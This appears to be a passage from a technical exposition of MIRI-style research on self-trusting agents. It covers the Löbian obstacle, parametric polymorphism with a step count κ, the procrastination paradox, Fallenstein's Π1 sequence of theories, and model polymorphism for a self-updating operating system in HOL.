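- If the child performs an action b at time v, then T<sub>κ</sub> proves that doing b at v keeps the world safe up to v + κ.
- The child cannot act before time t + 1.
- Until the child acts, the world stays in ∅.

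The parent must show that if it builds the child, the world is safe at every time up to t + κ. The parent does not know whether κ is 0, so it argues by cases.

If κ is 0, the parent only has to show that the world is safe up to time t. The child has not acted by then, and inaction leaves ∅ in place, so the world is still in ∅. This argument does not use the child's proofs.

Suppose instead that κ > 0. If the child never acts, the world always stays in ∅, again because inaction leaves ∅ unchanged. If the child does act, let b be one of its actions and v the time of that action.

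1. T<sub>κ</sub> proves "do(b, v) → the world is safe at every time up to v + κ".
2. Since κ > 0, the extra axiom applies: do(b, v) → the world is safe at every time up to v + κ − 1.
3. The child does perform b at v, so the world is safe at every time up to v + κ − 1.
4. The child acts at t + 1 or later, so v + κ − 1 is at least t + κ.
5. So the world is safe at every time up to t + κ.

Every case ends with the statement the parent needed, so T<sub>κ</sub> proves it with no condition on κ, and the parent may build the child. The child can use the same argument to build a grandchild, because the argument does not depend on the value of t.

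The child's action b and its time v are arbitrary, as the Vingean principle requires. The child may be faster than its parent or search proofs in a different order, as long as it acts only on proofs of the right kind. It may also use fewer axioms, because a proof from some of the axioms of T<sub>κ</sub> is still a proof in T<sub>κ</sub>.

The argument only has to cover one action, even if the child performs many. To act at time v, the child must prove that the world will be safe up to v + κ, including from the effects of its own later actions. An agent that stays switched on must therefore reason about its later self just as it would about a successor.

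### A room with two levers

A room contains a lamp, a green lever and a red lever. The lamp is off at first, and this is ∅. Pulling either lever turns the lamp on at once, and a lit lamp in an undamaged room is G. The first pull locks both levers. The green lever has no other effect, but the red one also starts an electrical fault that sets the room on fire five steps after the pull. Apart from pulling a lever, an agent can build another agent and switch itself off. The new agent can act from the next time step.

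Agent A is in control at time 0 and considers building a faster agent, B. A has not worked out which lever B would pull, or when.

If κ is 3, A has to prove that the room is safe at times 0 to 3. If B pulls a lever at time 1, it must have a proof that covers times up to 1 + 3 = 4. A can rely on this proof only with κ lowered to 2, so only up to time 1 + 2 = 3, which is exactly as far as A needs. If B waits until time 2, its proof covers times up to 5, and A can rely on it up to 4, one step more than necessary. If B never does anything, the lamp is off at times 0 to 3 and the room is in ∅.

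When κ is 0, A has to prove only that the room is safe at time 0. B cannot touch a lever until time 1, so the lamp is off at time 0. B might pull a lever at time 1 because it has a proof that covers times up to 1 + 0 = 1. A doesn't need to rely on that proof, and it couldn't, because the extra axioms have no effect when κ is 0.

A has one proof, which contains the letter κ. These two calculations show what that proof means under two readings, but A does not carry them out separately.

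Once A has built B, B must choose a lever. The green one is easy to justify because pulling it turns on the lamp and locks the levers, and nothing further happens. The room is therefore safe at every later time, including up to the deadline, whatever κ is.

If B pulls the red lever at time 1, a fire starts at time 6. Before pulling it, B would have to prove that doing so keeps the room safe up to time 1 + κ. If κ is 3, this sentence is true, because the fire has not started by time 4. If κ is 5, the room has to stay safe up to time 6. Every theorem of T<sub>κ</sub> is true whichever number κ stands for, so if B found a proof and pulled the lever, the room would have to be safe at time 6. But it would be on fire then, so B never pulls the red lever. A longer delay before the fire would make no difference, because for any delay, κ could stand for a larger number.

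### Why the deadline is t + κ

The criterion of action includes κ, a number that nobody has specified, because A cannot prove outright that the lever room will be safe for ever. If κ > 0, B's proof gives A this full conclusion, since "safe for ever" does not contain κ and so loses nothing when κ is lowered. But if κ is 0, A knows nothing about what B will do from time 1 onwards. A can therefore prove only "if κ > 0, the room is safe for ever", and it cannot remove the condition.

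A fixed deadline fails for the same reason. Suppose each agent had to prove the room safe for the next 1,000 steps. With κ read as 0, A would still have to prove the room safe at times 1 to 1,000, and the axioms would give it no reason to trust B over that period. Even a fixed deadline of one step would be too long. A deadline of t + κ avoids this problem because, when κ is read as 0, the parent has no reason to trust the child but also has nothing to prove.

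Another option is to keep "safe for ever" and let agents act on the conditional statement "if κ > 0, the world is safe for ever". When the parent relies on a child's proof of this statement, κ − 1 replaces κ in the condition as well, so the parent gets only "if κ − 1 > 0, the world is safe for ever". This doesn't cover κ = 1, which the parent's rule requires, so the parent cannot build a child that follows the same rule. The parent could act on the weaker statement that begins "if κ > 1", its own parent could act on one that begins "if κ > 2", and so on. Each generation would then follow a different rule, as in the finite tower of theories.

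Each agent's deadline must also depend on when it acts. If every agent had to prove the room safe up to a fixed time κ, then with κ read as 3, A would need safety up to time 3. B's proof would cover times up to 3, but A could rely on it only up to time 2. With the deadline t + κ, B's deadline is one step later than A's because B acts one step later, and this makes up for the lost step. For the same reason, the proof fails if the child can act in the same step in which the parent builds it. With v = t, the parent could rely on the child's proof only up to t + κ − 1, one step short of the parent's deadline.

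### Three agents in a row

Suppose A builds B at time 0, B builds C at time 1, and C pulls the green lever at time 2. The table lists the times that each agent's own proof covers and the times for which its parent can rely on that proof.

| Agent | Acts at | Own proof, κ = 3 | Parent can rely on, κ = 3 | Own proof, κ = 0 | Parent can rely on, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | time 0 | up to time 3 | (no parent) | time 0 only | (no parent) |
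| B | time 1 | up to time 4 | up to time 3 | up to time 1 | nothing |
| C | time 2 | up to time 5 | up to time 4 | up to time 2 | nothing |

With κ read as 3, B's proof provides exactly the times that A has to cover, and C's proof does the same for B. With κ read as 0, the parents get nothing from their children's proofs. But A has to cover only time 0, before B has acted, and B has to cover only times 0 and 1, before C has acted. The lamp is off at all of these times.

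In both readings, the deadlines move forward from one agent to the next. B's proof covers κ steps from time 1, not just what is left of A's three steps, and C's proof covers κ steps from time 2. In the finite tower, by contrast, each child has a weaker theory than its parent.

The value of κ decreases, but only in the explanation of why A's theorem is true. With κ read as 3, A's theorem is true because B's theorem is true with κ read as 2, which covers times up to 1 + 2 = 3. B's theorem is true in turn because C's is true with κ read as 1, which covers times up to 2 + 1 = 3. If C built a fourth agent D instead of pulling the lever, D would act at time 3, and its theorem would enter with κ read as 0, covering times up to 3 + 0 = 3. If D built a fifth agent E, the explanation would still end with D, because E could not act until time 4, after the deadline. The agents themselves keep the same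 theory and the same criterion, and E can build a successor as easily as A did.

### What an onlooker can conclude

An outside observer who accepts that all the theorems of T<sub>κ</sub> are true for every natural number κ can conclude that the room is safe at all times, not just for three steps. A acted at time 0, so it had a proof that its action would keep the room safe up to time κ. This theorem is true when κ is 1,000,000, so the room is safe at every time up to 1,000,000. The same argument works for any other time.

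The onlooker needs only A's proof for this, and doesn't have to look at B or C or know how many agents will follow them. *How to cheat Löb's theorem* draws the same conclusion for the game, where the player's program accepts a rewrite once it has a proof that its values will survive K further rewrites. Since K can stand for any number, any finite number of rewrites is safe.

The conclusion depends on T. If T describes the levers incorrectly, A's proof does not apply to the real room. The onlooker must also trust more mathematics than the agents do. One can formalize the outside argument with the tower of theories. If T<sub>κ</sub> proves that the room is safe up to time κ, then T<sub>n</sub> proves that it is safe up to time n, for each n. T<sub>ω</sub> therefore proves each of these statements separately, and T<sub>ω+1</sub>, which trusts T<sub>ω</sub>, proves the single statement that the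 room is safe up to time n for every n.

### Why the agents cannot conclude the same

A can follow most of this argument. Once it has found its proof, A can prove that the proof exists. It can also prove that for every n, T<sub>n</sub> proves the room safe up to time n, because this only involves converting one kind of proof into another. But A cannot infer from the existence of a proof for every n that the room is safe at every time. PA cannot make the corresponding inference in the hydra game.

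A cleverer use of T<sub>κ</sub> would not get around this. The statement "if A builds B, the room is safe at all times" does not contain κ, and T<sub>κ</sub> proves a κ-free statement only if the base theory T does. T has no axioms about the soundness of T<sub>κ</sub>, so A has no general reason within T to believe what B proves. A could still reach the conclusion in T by working out B's moves one by one, which might be feasible in a room with two levers but would not be for a child much smarter than its parent.

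A can also prove that if κ is at least 1,000,000, the room is safe up to time 1,000,000, and likewise for any other number. But it can never prove that κ is at least 1,000,000, so from A's point of view the guarantee ends at some unknown time. A cannot rule out that κ is 0 and that T<sub>κ</sub> proves a contradiction. There would then be proofs in favour of every action, and B might pull the red lever at time 1. A may still build B, because when κ is interpreted as 0, A's criterion covers only time 0.

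None of this is a prediction that the chain will break. In a May 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, a writer called Squark discussed a variant of Fallenstein's construction that Squark had devised. Squark wrote that agents using the variant think their chain is in effect finite, because at some point the n-th agent will discover that κ is not greater than n and will fail to build a successor as strong as itself. Nate Soares replied that an agent using parametric polymorphism never discovers anything about κ. It can always build the next agent, and the theory itself proves that it can. Squark answered that Soares was describing Fallenstein's original construction, and that the variant worked differently.

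Soares identified a problem with what Fallenstein's agents believe about their successors. If κ is 0, as far as the agent can tell, its successor's theory may be inconsistent. The agent builds the successor anyway, because its goal is for the world to be safe for at least κ steps, and nothing that happens after step κ affects whether it meets that goal.

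## A button that must be pressed: which goals a step count can express

An agent that cares only about the next κ steps can still keep a room from burning, because a fire at any particular time breaks its criterion for some value of κ. Goals that require an agent to get something done are harder. In the lever room, the lamp could stay off forever, so an agent that never pulled a lever broke no rule. Fallenstein and Soares consider a goal that doesn't allow this kind of inaction, in which somebody has to press a certain button, no matter when.

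### How full self-trust leads to endless delay

At each time step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. If it fully trusts its own later proofs, it can reason as follows.

1. If the agent waits now, then at the next step it will either press or wait again.
2. If it presses at the next step, it meets the goal.
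3. If it waits again, it will have found a proof that waiting leads to a press at some later time. Its proofs are reliable, so that press will come.
4. Either way somebody presses the button, so waiting now is fine.

The agent therefore waits. The same argument applies at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

In their formal model, an agent departs from its fallback action only if it has proved the alternative at least as good. To show that handing over to a successor can pass this test, they use three premises:

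- The expected utility of handing over is the average of what the successor's actions achieve, weighted by the probability of each observation it might make. An extra term covers the chance that the agent stops working as a program that observes and acts.
- If the successor always took its own fallback action, the result would be at least as good as the present agent's fallback.
- The agent's theory T proves the soundness schema for the successor's theory T′.

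The last premise, which serves as the model's trust condition, implies that whatever the successor does is at least as good as the successor's fallback. Together with the other premises, which concern the environment, this implies that the handover is at least as good as the present agent's fallback.

For the button, the fallback is to press, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next action is worth. If T′ = T and the trust condition holds, the agent can prove that waiting is also worth 1, because its next action will be either to press, which is worth 1, or to wait, which it does only with a proof that waiting is worth at least 1. But if the agent always waits, the value of waiting simply equals itself. Any number satisfies that equation, so nothing supports the value of 1.

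By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory of the usual kind satisfies the trust condition with T′ = T. If both theories are ZFC, the agent cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore say that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox, and warn that removing the obstacle could bring the paradox back. They cite two earlier attempts that ran into a version of it. One of these, by Christiano and colleagues, assigns probabilities to statements instead of proving them, so the paradox can arise without formal proofs.

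### The button under Tκ

An agent that uses T<sub>κ</sub> must prove a claim about the next κ steps. For the button, the closest such claim is that some agent presses it by time t + κ. If nobody has pressed it before time t, pressing it at t satisfies this criterion, since t is no later than t + κ for any κ.

To justify waiting, the agent can try the argument by cases that justified building a child.

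1. Let κ be greater than 0. At time t + 1, the agent will either press or have a proof in T<sub>κ</sub> that waiting leads to a press by time t + 1 + κ.
2. If it presses at t + 1, the press comes no later than t + κ.
3. If it has the proof instead, the extra axiom replaces κ with κ − 1, so a press comes by time t + 1 + κ − 1, which is t + κ.
4. So if κ > 0, waiting at time t leads to a press by time t + κ.
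5. Let κ be 0. The agent now needs a press by time t. It is waiting at time t and nobody else can press before t + 1, so the claim is false.

T<sub>κ</sub> proves line 4, but it cannot prove the claim about waiting without line 4's condition. Every theorem of T<sub>κ</sub> is true when κ is 0, and by line 5 the claim is false in that case. So the agent finds no proof of the claim and presses the button at once.

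The case κ = 0 caused no trouble for the safety goal, because "the room is safe at every time up to t + κ" then covers only time t, when the child has not yet acted. A smaller κ makes a safety goal easier to meet, because there are fewer times to cover, but it makes a goal like pressing the button harder, because the press has to come sooner.

This rules out endless delay, but also delegation. Suppose an agent has no arm but can build a robot that will press the button one step later. Even if the agent has checked the robot's program and is certain that it will press at t + 1, the agent is not allowed to build it, because when κ is read as 0 the criterion requires a press by time t. The agent finds no acceptable action and does nothing, so the button stays unpressed.

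The designers could remove κ from the criterion and ask only for a proof that somebody presses the button at some time. But this claim is κ-free, so the soundness axioms would not help to prove it, and the agent would have to work out the robot's moves in advance.

### A deadline turns the button into a safety goal

Suppose the designers instead want somebody to press the button by time 10. Any failure would be evident at time 10, so they can restate this as a safety goal. The world counts as safe at every time before 10, and from time 10 onwards if somebody pressed the button by time 10.

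They also have to change the default. In the lever room, an idle agent left everything as it was. Here, an agent that finds no proof of anything better waits until time 10 and then presses the button, which requires a clock and a working arm but no proof.

Suppose an agent at time 8 considers handing over to a child that follows the same rules and can act from time 9. The table compares this deadline goal with the goal of avoiding a fire and with the earlier version of the button goal.

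| What the agent must prove at time 8 | With κ read as 0 | With κ read as 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No fire at any time up to 8 + κ | No fire at time 8. The child has not acted, so this is true | No fire up to time 11. If the child acts at time 9, its proof covers times up to 12 and the agent can rely on it up to 11 |
| A press by time 8 + κ | A press by time 8. This is false if the agent hands over | A press by time 11. The child presses at time 9, or has a proof of a press by time 12, which the axiom brings forward to 11 |
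| A press by time 10, stated as a safety goal | Nothing, because time 8 is before the deadline | A press by time 10. The child does this by default, or has a proof that the agent can rely on up to time 11 |

Only the middle goal prevents the handover. Until time 10, the deadline goal lets the agent wait, build a robot or leave the pressing to a faster successor. At time 10, with κ read as 0, any action other than pressing would require a proof that somebody has pressed by then. That claim would be false, and the agent has no proof of it, so it presses by default.

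An agent also cannot sabotage the default while the deadline is still far off. It cannot justify cutting the power to the only arm at time 4, just as B could not justify pulling the red lever. With κ read as 5, the cut would look harmless because the claim would cover times only up to 9, but with κ read as 6, the claim would cover time 10, when the failure shows.

Squark gave a general condition for goals of this kind in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* (2014). Every sequence of events that violates the goal must have a finite opening stretch that already makes the violation certain. In Squark's example, an agent must output m² + 1 at each step m, giving 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on. If it ever departs from this sequence, the first departure must be a 0. Like the press at time 10, the 0 is an acceptable move that is available whenever the agent lacks a proof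 for anything else. A goal with no deadline fails the condition, because somebody could still press the button after any finite wait.

The agent must be able to establish the outcome of its default without trusting its own proofs. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with the Gödel machine, whose default is to remain a Gödel machine. It can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine could approve any policy, including the best one. So the Gödel machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its default.

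A deadline also changes the goal. If the designers choose time 10, a press at time 11 is a failure, even if they would have been just as happy with it. An agent that keeps finding reasons to wait may not press the button until the deadline, even if that is very late.

### An endless sequence of theories that trust each other about safety

Fallenstein and Soares also describe a partial solution that does not use κ. It relies on a sequence of theories that Fallenstein and Paul Christiano worked out at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. The theory T<sub>n</sub> in this sequence consists of PA and one further axiom:

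If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, no number codes such a proof. For any particular n, PA can prove by direct computation that n does not code one, so T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent. That is enough for T<sub>n</sub> to trust T<sub>n+1</sub> about Π1 statements.

1. Suppose T<sub>n+1</sub> proves that every number has some property P that a computer can check.
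2. If some number k lacked P, a computer could verify this. PA would then prove that k lacks P, and so would T<sub>n+1</sub>, which contains PA.
3. T<sub>n+1</sub> would then prove a contradiction, but it is consistent.
4. So every number has P.

This reasoning can be carried out in T<sub>n</sub>, but it doesn't extend to "somebody presses the button at some time". If that statement is false, no finite calculation exposes the error, and a consistent theory can still prove it, just as a consistent theory can include the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction".

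Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable, a computer could check for each time t whether the world still exists at t, so the goal is a Π1 statement.

In the lever room, agent A could use T<sub>0</sub> and its successor B could use T<sub>1</sub>. B pulls a lever only if it has proved in T<sub>1</sub> that the room will then be safe at all times. This safety claim is a Π1 statement, so A can rely on it in full, and if B never acts, the lamp stays off. A can therefore prove that building B keeps the room safe at all times. An agent that uses T<sub>κ</sub> cannot reach this conclusion by trusting B's proofs.

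To show that these theories are sound, Fallenstein assumes that ZFC is consistent, but the proof begins inside ZFC by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest number n would then code a contradiction. The condition in T<sub>n</sub>'s extra axiom would be false, so T<sub>n</sub> would prove only what PA proves. T<sub>n−1</sub> would then be equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", T<sub>n−2</sub> would add the consistency of that theory, and so on down to T<sub>0</sub>. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T<sub>0</sub> is consistent".

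If T<sub>0</sub> were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this, since the contradiction can be checked, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC can't do that if it is consistent, so T<sub>0</sub> is consistent. A consistent theory that contains PA proves only true Π1 statements. T<sub>0</sub> proves that T<sub>1</sub> is consistent, so T<sub>1</sub> is consistent, and the same argument applies to each later theory in the sequence. Every extra axiom is therefore true.

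This sequence is an alternative to T<sub>κ</sub>. An agent that uses T<sub>κ</sub> keeps the same theory as its parent and can trust proofs of statements of any form, but only if κ > 0, and it loses one step in doing so. In Fallenstein's sequence, an agent can trust proofs without this condition and without losing a step, but only proofs of Π1 statements. For example, if B proves that the program controlling a door lock always finishes its calculation, without giving a time limit, A cannot rely on the result.

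Each successor in the sequence also has to use a slightly weaker theory than its parent. T<sub>n</sub> proves everything T<sub>n+1</sub> proves and the consistency of T<sub>n+1</sub>, which T<sub>n+1</sub> can't prove. Unlike the finite tower, the sequence never runs out of weaker theories, but no agent can build an exact copy of itself.

T<sub>κ</sub> can prove in general that its agents can build successors. PA can confirm each link in Fallenstein's sequence separately, but cannot prove the single statement that every link holds. Łełyk and Walsh report a general result of this kind by Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. If a computer lists an endless sequence of consistent theories, all containing PA, then PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. An agent can still approve its successor, because that requires only the next link.

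### How discounting brings expected utility within reach

Many agents need to compare actions by how good their results are, which a yes-or-no safety goal does not allow. Fallenstein and Soares show that such agents can use the Π1 sequence if they discount the future. Suppose an action yields a utility between 0 and 1 at each future step t. The agent gives each step a weight γ<sub>t</sub>, and the weights have a finite sum. Write u(t) for the expected utility of a new action at step t and f(t) for that of the fallback. The agent must prove

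γ<sub>0</sub>u(0) + γ<sub>1</sub>u(1) + γ<sub>2</sub>u(2) + ... ≥ γ<sub>0</sub>f(0) + γ<sub>1</sub>f(1) + γ<sub>2</sub>f(2) + ...

Both sides are infinite sums, so a computer cannot simply add them up. Fallenstein and Soares replace the inequality with a claim about finite pieces. For all numbers M and N,

[γ<sub>0</sub>u(0) + ... + γ<sub>M</sub>u(M)] + (the total weight of all steps after M) ≥ γ<sub>0</sub>f(0) + ... + γ<sub>N</sub>f(N)

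Each step has a utility from 0 to 1, so the left side is the most the new action could achieve given its first M + 1 steps, and the right side is the least the fallback could achieve given its first N + 1 steps.

The finite version is equivalent to the original inequality. If the new action is at least as good as the fallback, the left side is never smaller than the right. If the new action is worse, the left side falls below the right once M and N are large enough. A computer can check the finite version for each M and N if the utilities, the weights and the total weight are rational numbers it can calculate. The claim that it holds for every M and N is therefore a Π1 statement, and T<sub>n</sub> can trust T<sub>n+1</sub> about it.

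Let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. After ten steps, the remaining weights add up to only 1/1,024, so nothing that happens later can change a total by more than 0.001.

Suppose the fallback yields 0.6 at every step, for a total of 0.6, while a new action yields nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a total of 0.5. After its first step, the new action can reach at most 0.5. The fallback has accumulated 0.3 after one step, 0.45 after two and 0.525 after three. Since 0.525 exceeds 0.5, the inequality fails at the third step, and there is no need to look further ahead.

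For the button, let the utility be 0 at each step before the press and 1 at each step from the press onwards. A press now is worth 1, a press one step later 1/2, and a press ten steps later 1/1,024. If the fallback is to press now, the agent can't justify waiting, because it would lose the first 1/2, which no later success can make up for. But unlike the original agent, this one prefers an earlier press.

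Discounting also gives distant disasters very little weight. With these weights, a fire that starts at step 20 and never goes out affects less than a millionth of the total. An agent would accept that fire in return for an improvement of 0.001 at the start. Slower discounting postpones the problem. If each weight is 99% of the one before, less than 0.001 of the total weight remains after 688 steps. But the weights must have a finite sum, so even the worst outcome counts for almost nothing if it starts late enough.

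If a history instead gets the value 1 when no fire ever starts and 0 otherwise, the agent can use this goal as an absolute requirement in the Π1 sequence, but not to compare an action with its fallback. "No fire ever starts" is a Π1 statement, but "the new action is at least as good as the fallback" is not, because it means that either no fire ever starts under the new action or one does start under the fallback. Refuting it would require finding a fire under the new action and establishing that the fallback never leads to one, and no finite check can establish the second part.

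Expected utility fits less well with a step count. Squark objected that if utility depends only on what happens up to time κ, an agent that knows nothing about κ cannot prove any useful bound on its utility. With the weights 1/2, 1/4 and so on, an agent that obtains a utility of 1 at every step accumulates 15/16 by step 3. But κ might be 0, so the agent can prove only that its total up to step κ is at least 1/2. With the slower weights, which start at 0.01, it can prove only that the total is at least 0.01.

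### Why endless chains cannot have full trust

The Π1 sequence trusts successors about only some statements, whereas each theory in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's earlier chain trusts the next about every formula. The button example shows the drawback of this unrestricted trust. Suppose the agent at time n uses the n-th theory of their chain and waits only if it finds a proof that waiting leads to the button being pressed at some time.

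The agent at time 0 knows that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. It trusts that proof, so it concludes that somebody will press the button, and it waits. Every later agent can do the same if its search for proofs is long enough. The first theory in the chain then proves that somebody presses the button, although nobody ever does.

The theory is still consistent, so by Gödel's completeness theorem some structure satisfies it. In every such structure, somebody presses the button at a "time" that isn't 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number. Stuart Armstrong and Fallenstein found, more generally, that an endless chain of theories in which each fully trusts the next has only nonstandard models, meaning structures that contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones.

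Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved the theorem about 2-consistent theories that Łełyk and Walsh take as their starting point, and it shows more precisely where the difficulty lies. A theory is 2-consistent if it stays consistent when one adds any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where a computer can check the part after "such that" for given x and y. "Every request eventually receives an answer" has this form. Equivalently, a 2-consistent theory proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that for every y ...", such as "from some time on, the lamp stays lit for ever".

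Łełyk and Walsh give a general form of the proof that no computer can list an endless sequence of such theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. For theories that contain PA, let D be the statement that there is a computer-listed sequence T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, ... in which T<sub>0</sub> is 2-consistent and every T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is 2-consistent. We then reason in PA with D as an extra axiom.

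1. "For every n, there is a proof in T<sub>n</sub> that T<sub>n+1</sub> is 2-consistent" is a true statement of the form "for every x there is a y".
2. T<sub>0</sub> is 2-consistent, so it stays consistent with this statement added.
3. T<sub>0</sub> also proves that T<sub>1</sub> is 2-consistent. With the added statement, it therefore proves D, because T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, T<sub>3</sub>, ... is a sequence of the required kind.
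4. So T<sub>0</sub> plus D is consistent. T<sub>0</sub> contains PA, so PA plus D is consistent as well.

So PA plus D proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem means it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that D is false, and since PA is sound, no such sequence exists.

In a computer-listed chain with full trust, then, the first theory cannot be 2-consistent. Neither can any later theory, since each begins an endless chain of its own. Every theory in the chain therefore proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

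Line 2 of the proof needs 2-consistency, because the statement about the links has the form "for every x there is a y". 1-consistency only guarantees that a theory stays consistent when true Π1 statements are added, which is too weak for that line. Pakhomov and Walsh found that a computer can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 1-consistent. Trust in such a sequence extends to claims like "somebody presses the button at some time". The agents still can't all wait, because a 1-consistent theory never proves a false claim of that form. If the first agent has a proof that waiting leads to a press, some later agent must fail to find a proof for waiting and press the button.

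Łełyk and Walsh's own results concern sequences that no computer can list, although a computer can list the axioms of each theory in them. Whether there is an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories, each proving the next 2-consistent, depends on how the sequence is defined in arithmetic. Such sequences would be hard for agents to use, because a parent can read its child's axioms from the child's program but may have no way to prove that they belong to the next theory in the sequence.

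## Model polymorphism: counting large cardinals instead of time steps

Logicians can justify trust in a theory by describing a structure that satisfies its axioms, because everything the theory proves is true in that structure. Each strongly inaccessible cardinal provides such a structure for set theory, and that structure contains all the smaller inaccessible cardinals. Model polymorphism uses these structures to justify a parent's trust in its child. A parent that assumes t + 1 nested cardinals can rely on proofs that assume only t of them, so the number of cardinals plays the role of κ.

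### How the idea changed between 2012 and 2015

Fallenstein's 2012 construction added a constant to Peano arithmetic and counted moves in a game. The 2013 version for agents with goals counted time steps. By 2014 Fallenstein and Soares were working with ZFC, where large cardinals are a familiar topic. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) cites their 2014 paper as the one in which model polymorphism was peer-reviewed. Soares was answering a reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, who believed the idea had never been peer-reviewed.

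In January 2015 Fallenstein and Soares published *Vingean Reflection*, a survey that was the fourth of six reports on MIRI's research agenda. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the survey argues that formal models of self-improvement should respect the Vingean principle, and that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not. It instead studies agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Section 6.3 describes model polymorphism, which MIRI's *New paper* calls an approach to machine self-verification.

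Later in 2015, Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar moved the technique into higher-order logic (HOL), which can express statements about all properties and functions as well as all numbers. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* gives the full construction. Their version needs no new constant or axioms. It counts updates to a program and makes each guarantee depend on an assumption about how large sets can be.

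### An operating system that can replace itself

Fallenstein and Kumar consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install a new version of itself. If it installed any version it received, that version might overwrite the file immediately.

To prevent this, the installer requires a proof that the new version will be safe until it is itself replaced. It also checks that the new version either has no installer or has one identical to the present installer, including the program that checks proofs. To verify such a system, its designers must establish that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. They must do this only once, because no update can alter the installer. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* makes a related proposal for programming languages in which a running program can change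 the meaning of its own code. Each change would have to carry a proof.

The simple rule also blocks improvements to the installer. If a programmer writes a faster proof checker, the comparison fails, even if the new checker accepts the same proofs as the old one. A more general installer would drop the comparison and accept any version that comes with a proof that all of it, including its installer, is safe.

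Such a proof is harder to give. To show that version v is safe, the programmer must show that the versions v installs are safe. Like a parent that builds a child, the programmer therefore needs the premise that provable statements are true. The designers of the original system need the same premise to trust the programmer's proof, so they must apply it to a proof that already relies on it.

### Why a plain reflection principle works only once

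Fallenstein and Kumar derive this premise by describing HOL within HOL. Outer HOL is the logic in which the designers reason, and inner HOL is the same logic with its formulas and proofs treated as data. Kumar and other colleagues had already proved that every statement provable in inner HOL is true in every structure that satisfies its axioms. So if a statement φ has the same meaning in one of these structures as it has outside, φ is true whenever it is provable in inner HOL.

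Outer HOL cannot prove that any such structure exists, since it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal. An infinite size X is strongly inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

- X is uncountable, which means that it is larger than the set of natural numbers.
- If a set is smaller than X, the collection of all its subsets is also smaller than X.
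- If a collection has fewer than X members, and each member is a set smaller than X, then the union of all these sets is smaller than X.

The size of the set of natural numbers meets the last two conditions. A finite set has only finitely many subsets, and finitely many finite sets have a finite union, so collecting subsets and taking finite unions never turns finite sets into an infinite one. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is out of reach in the same way, even starting from infinite sets. The sets below it therefore form a model of set theory, which contains a model of HOL.

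Let μ be a set of unspecified size, and let ind be the basic infinite set that HOL takes for granted. Fallenstein and Kumar obtain the following reflection principle:

If μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than ind, then φ is true whenever inner HOL proves φ.

The statement φ must not mention μ. The model consists of sets smaller than μ, so μ itself is not in it.

This principle is enough for only one update. It assumes that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which HOL cannot prove. So when the programmer uses the principle to show that version v is safe, the result is only the conditional statement "if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, v is safe".

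The designers can try to apply the reflection principle to this conditional statement. If the statement calls the cardinal μ, the principle requires μ to be smaller than itself, which is impossible. If the statement uses a different letter, ν, the principle requires both ν and μ to be strongly inaccessible, with ν smaller than μ, so the designers need two cardinals where the programmer's proof assumed one. Gödel's theorem makes some increase of this kind unavoidable.

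### Counting nested cardinals

The argument can be repeated. If n + 1 strongly inaccessible cardinals lie one inside another, the designers can trust proofs that assume n of them. Fallenstein and Kumar express the number of cardinals with a recursive definition, where P and Q are sets:

- LCA 0 P means that ind fits inside P.
- LCA (t+1) P means that P is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset Q for which LCA t Q holds.

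For example, LCA 2 μ means that μ is strongly inaccessible and contains a smaller strongly inaccessible Q, which contains a still smaller set R with room for ind. LCA 2 μ implies LCA 1 μ, because R is also a smaller subset of μ. In general, a higher number gives a stronger assumption. From here on, LCA t is short for LCA t μ.

The designers could choose a fixed number, such as a million, and allow the first update to assume 999,999 cardinals, the second 999,998, and so on. This would be the finite tower again. One of the anonymous reviewers in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) saw a similar, easier way around the Gödelian obstacle, since repeatedly adding reflection axioms lets agents build successors to any finite depth. Soares agreed that finite approaches help in a sense, but replied that MIRI was interested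 in the obstacle because the best existing models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference, not because it wanted to avoid picking a big number.

Instead of choosing a number, Fallenstein and Kumar have each proof cover every number at once.

### The installer's rule

Let Safe t v mean that version v and any later versions it permits keep the file intact through t updates. Safe 0 v covers only v's own behaviour until it is replaced, however long that takes. Safe (t+1) v holds if v behaves safely and every version it can install is safe for t updates.

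The installer accepts version v only if it comes with a proof in inner HOL of

for every t: LCA t → Safe t v

Fallenstein and Kumar prove a reflection principle for statements of this form. For every version v, if inner HOL proves the statement above, then

for every t: LCA (t+1) → Safe t v

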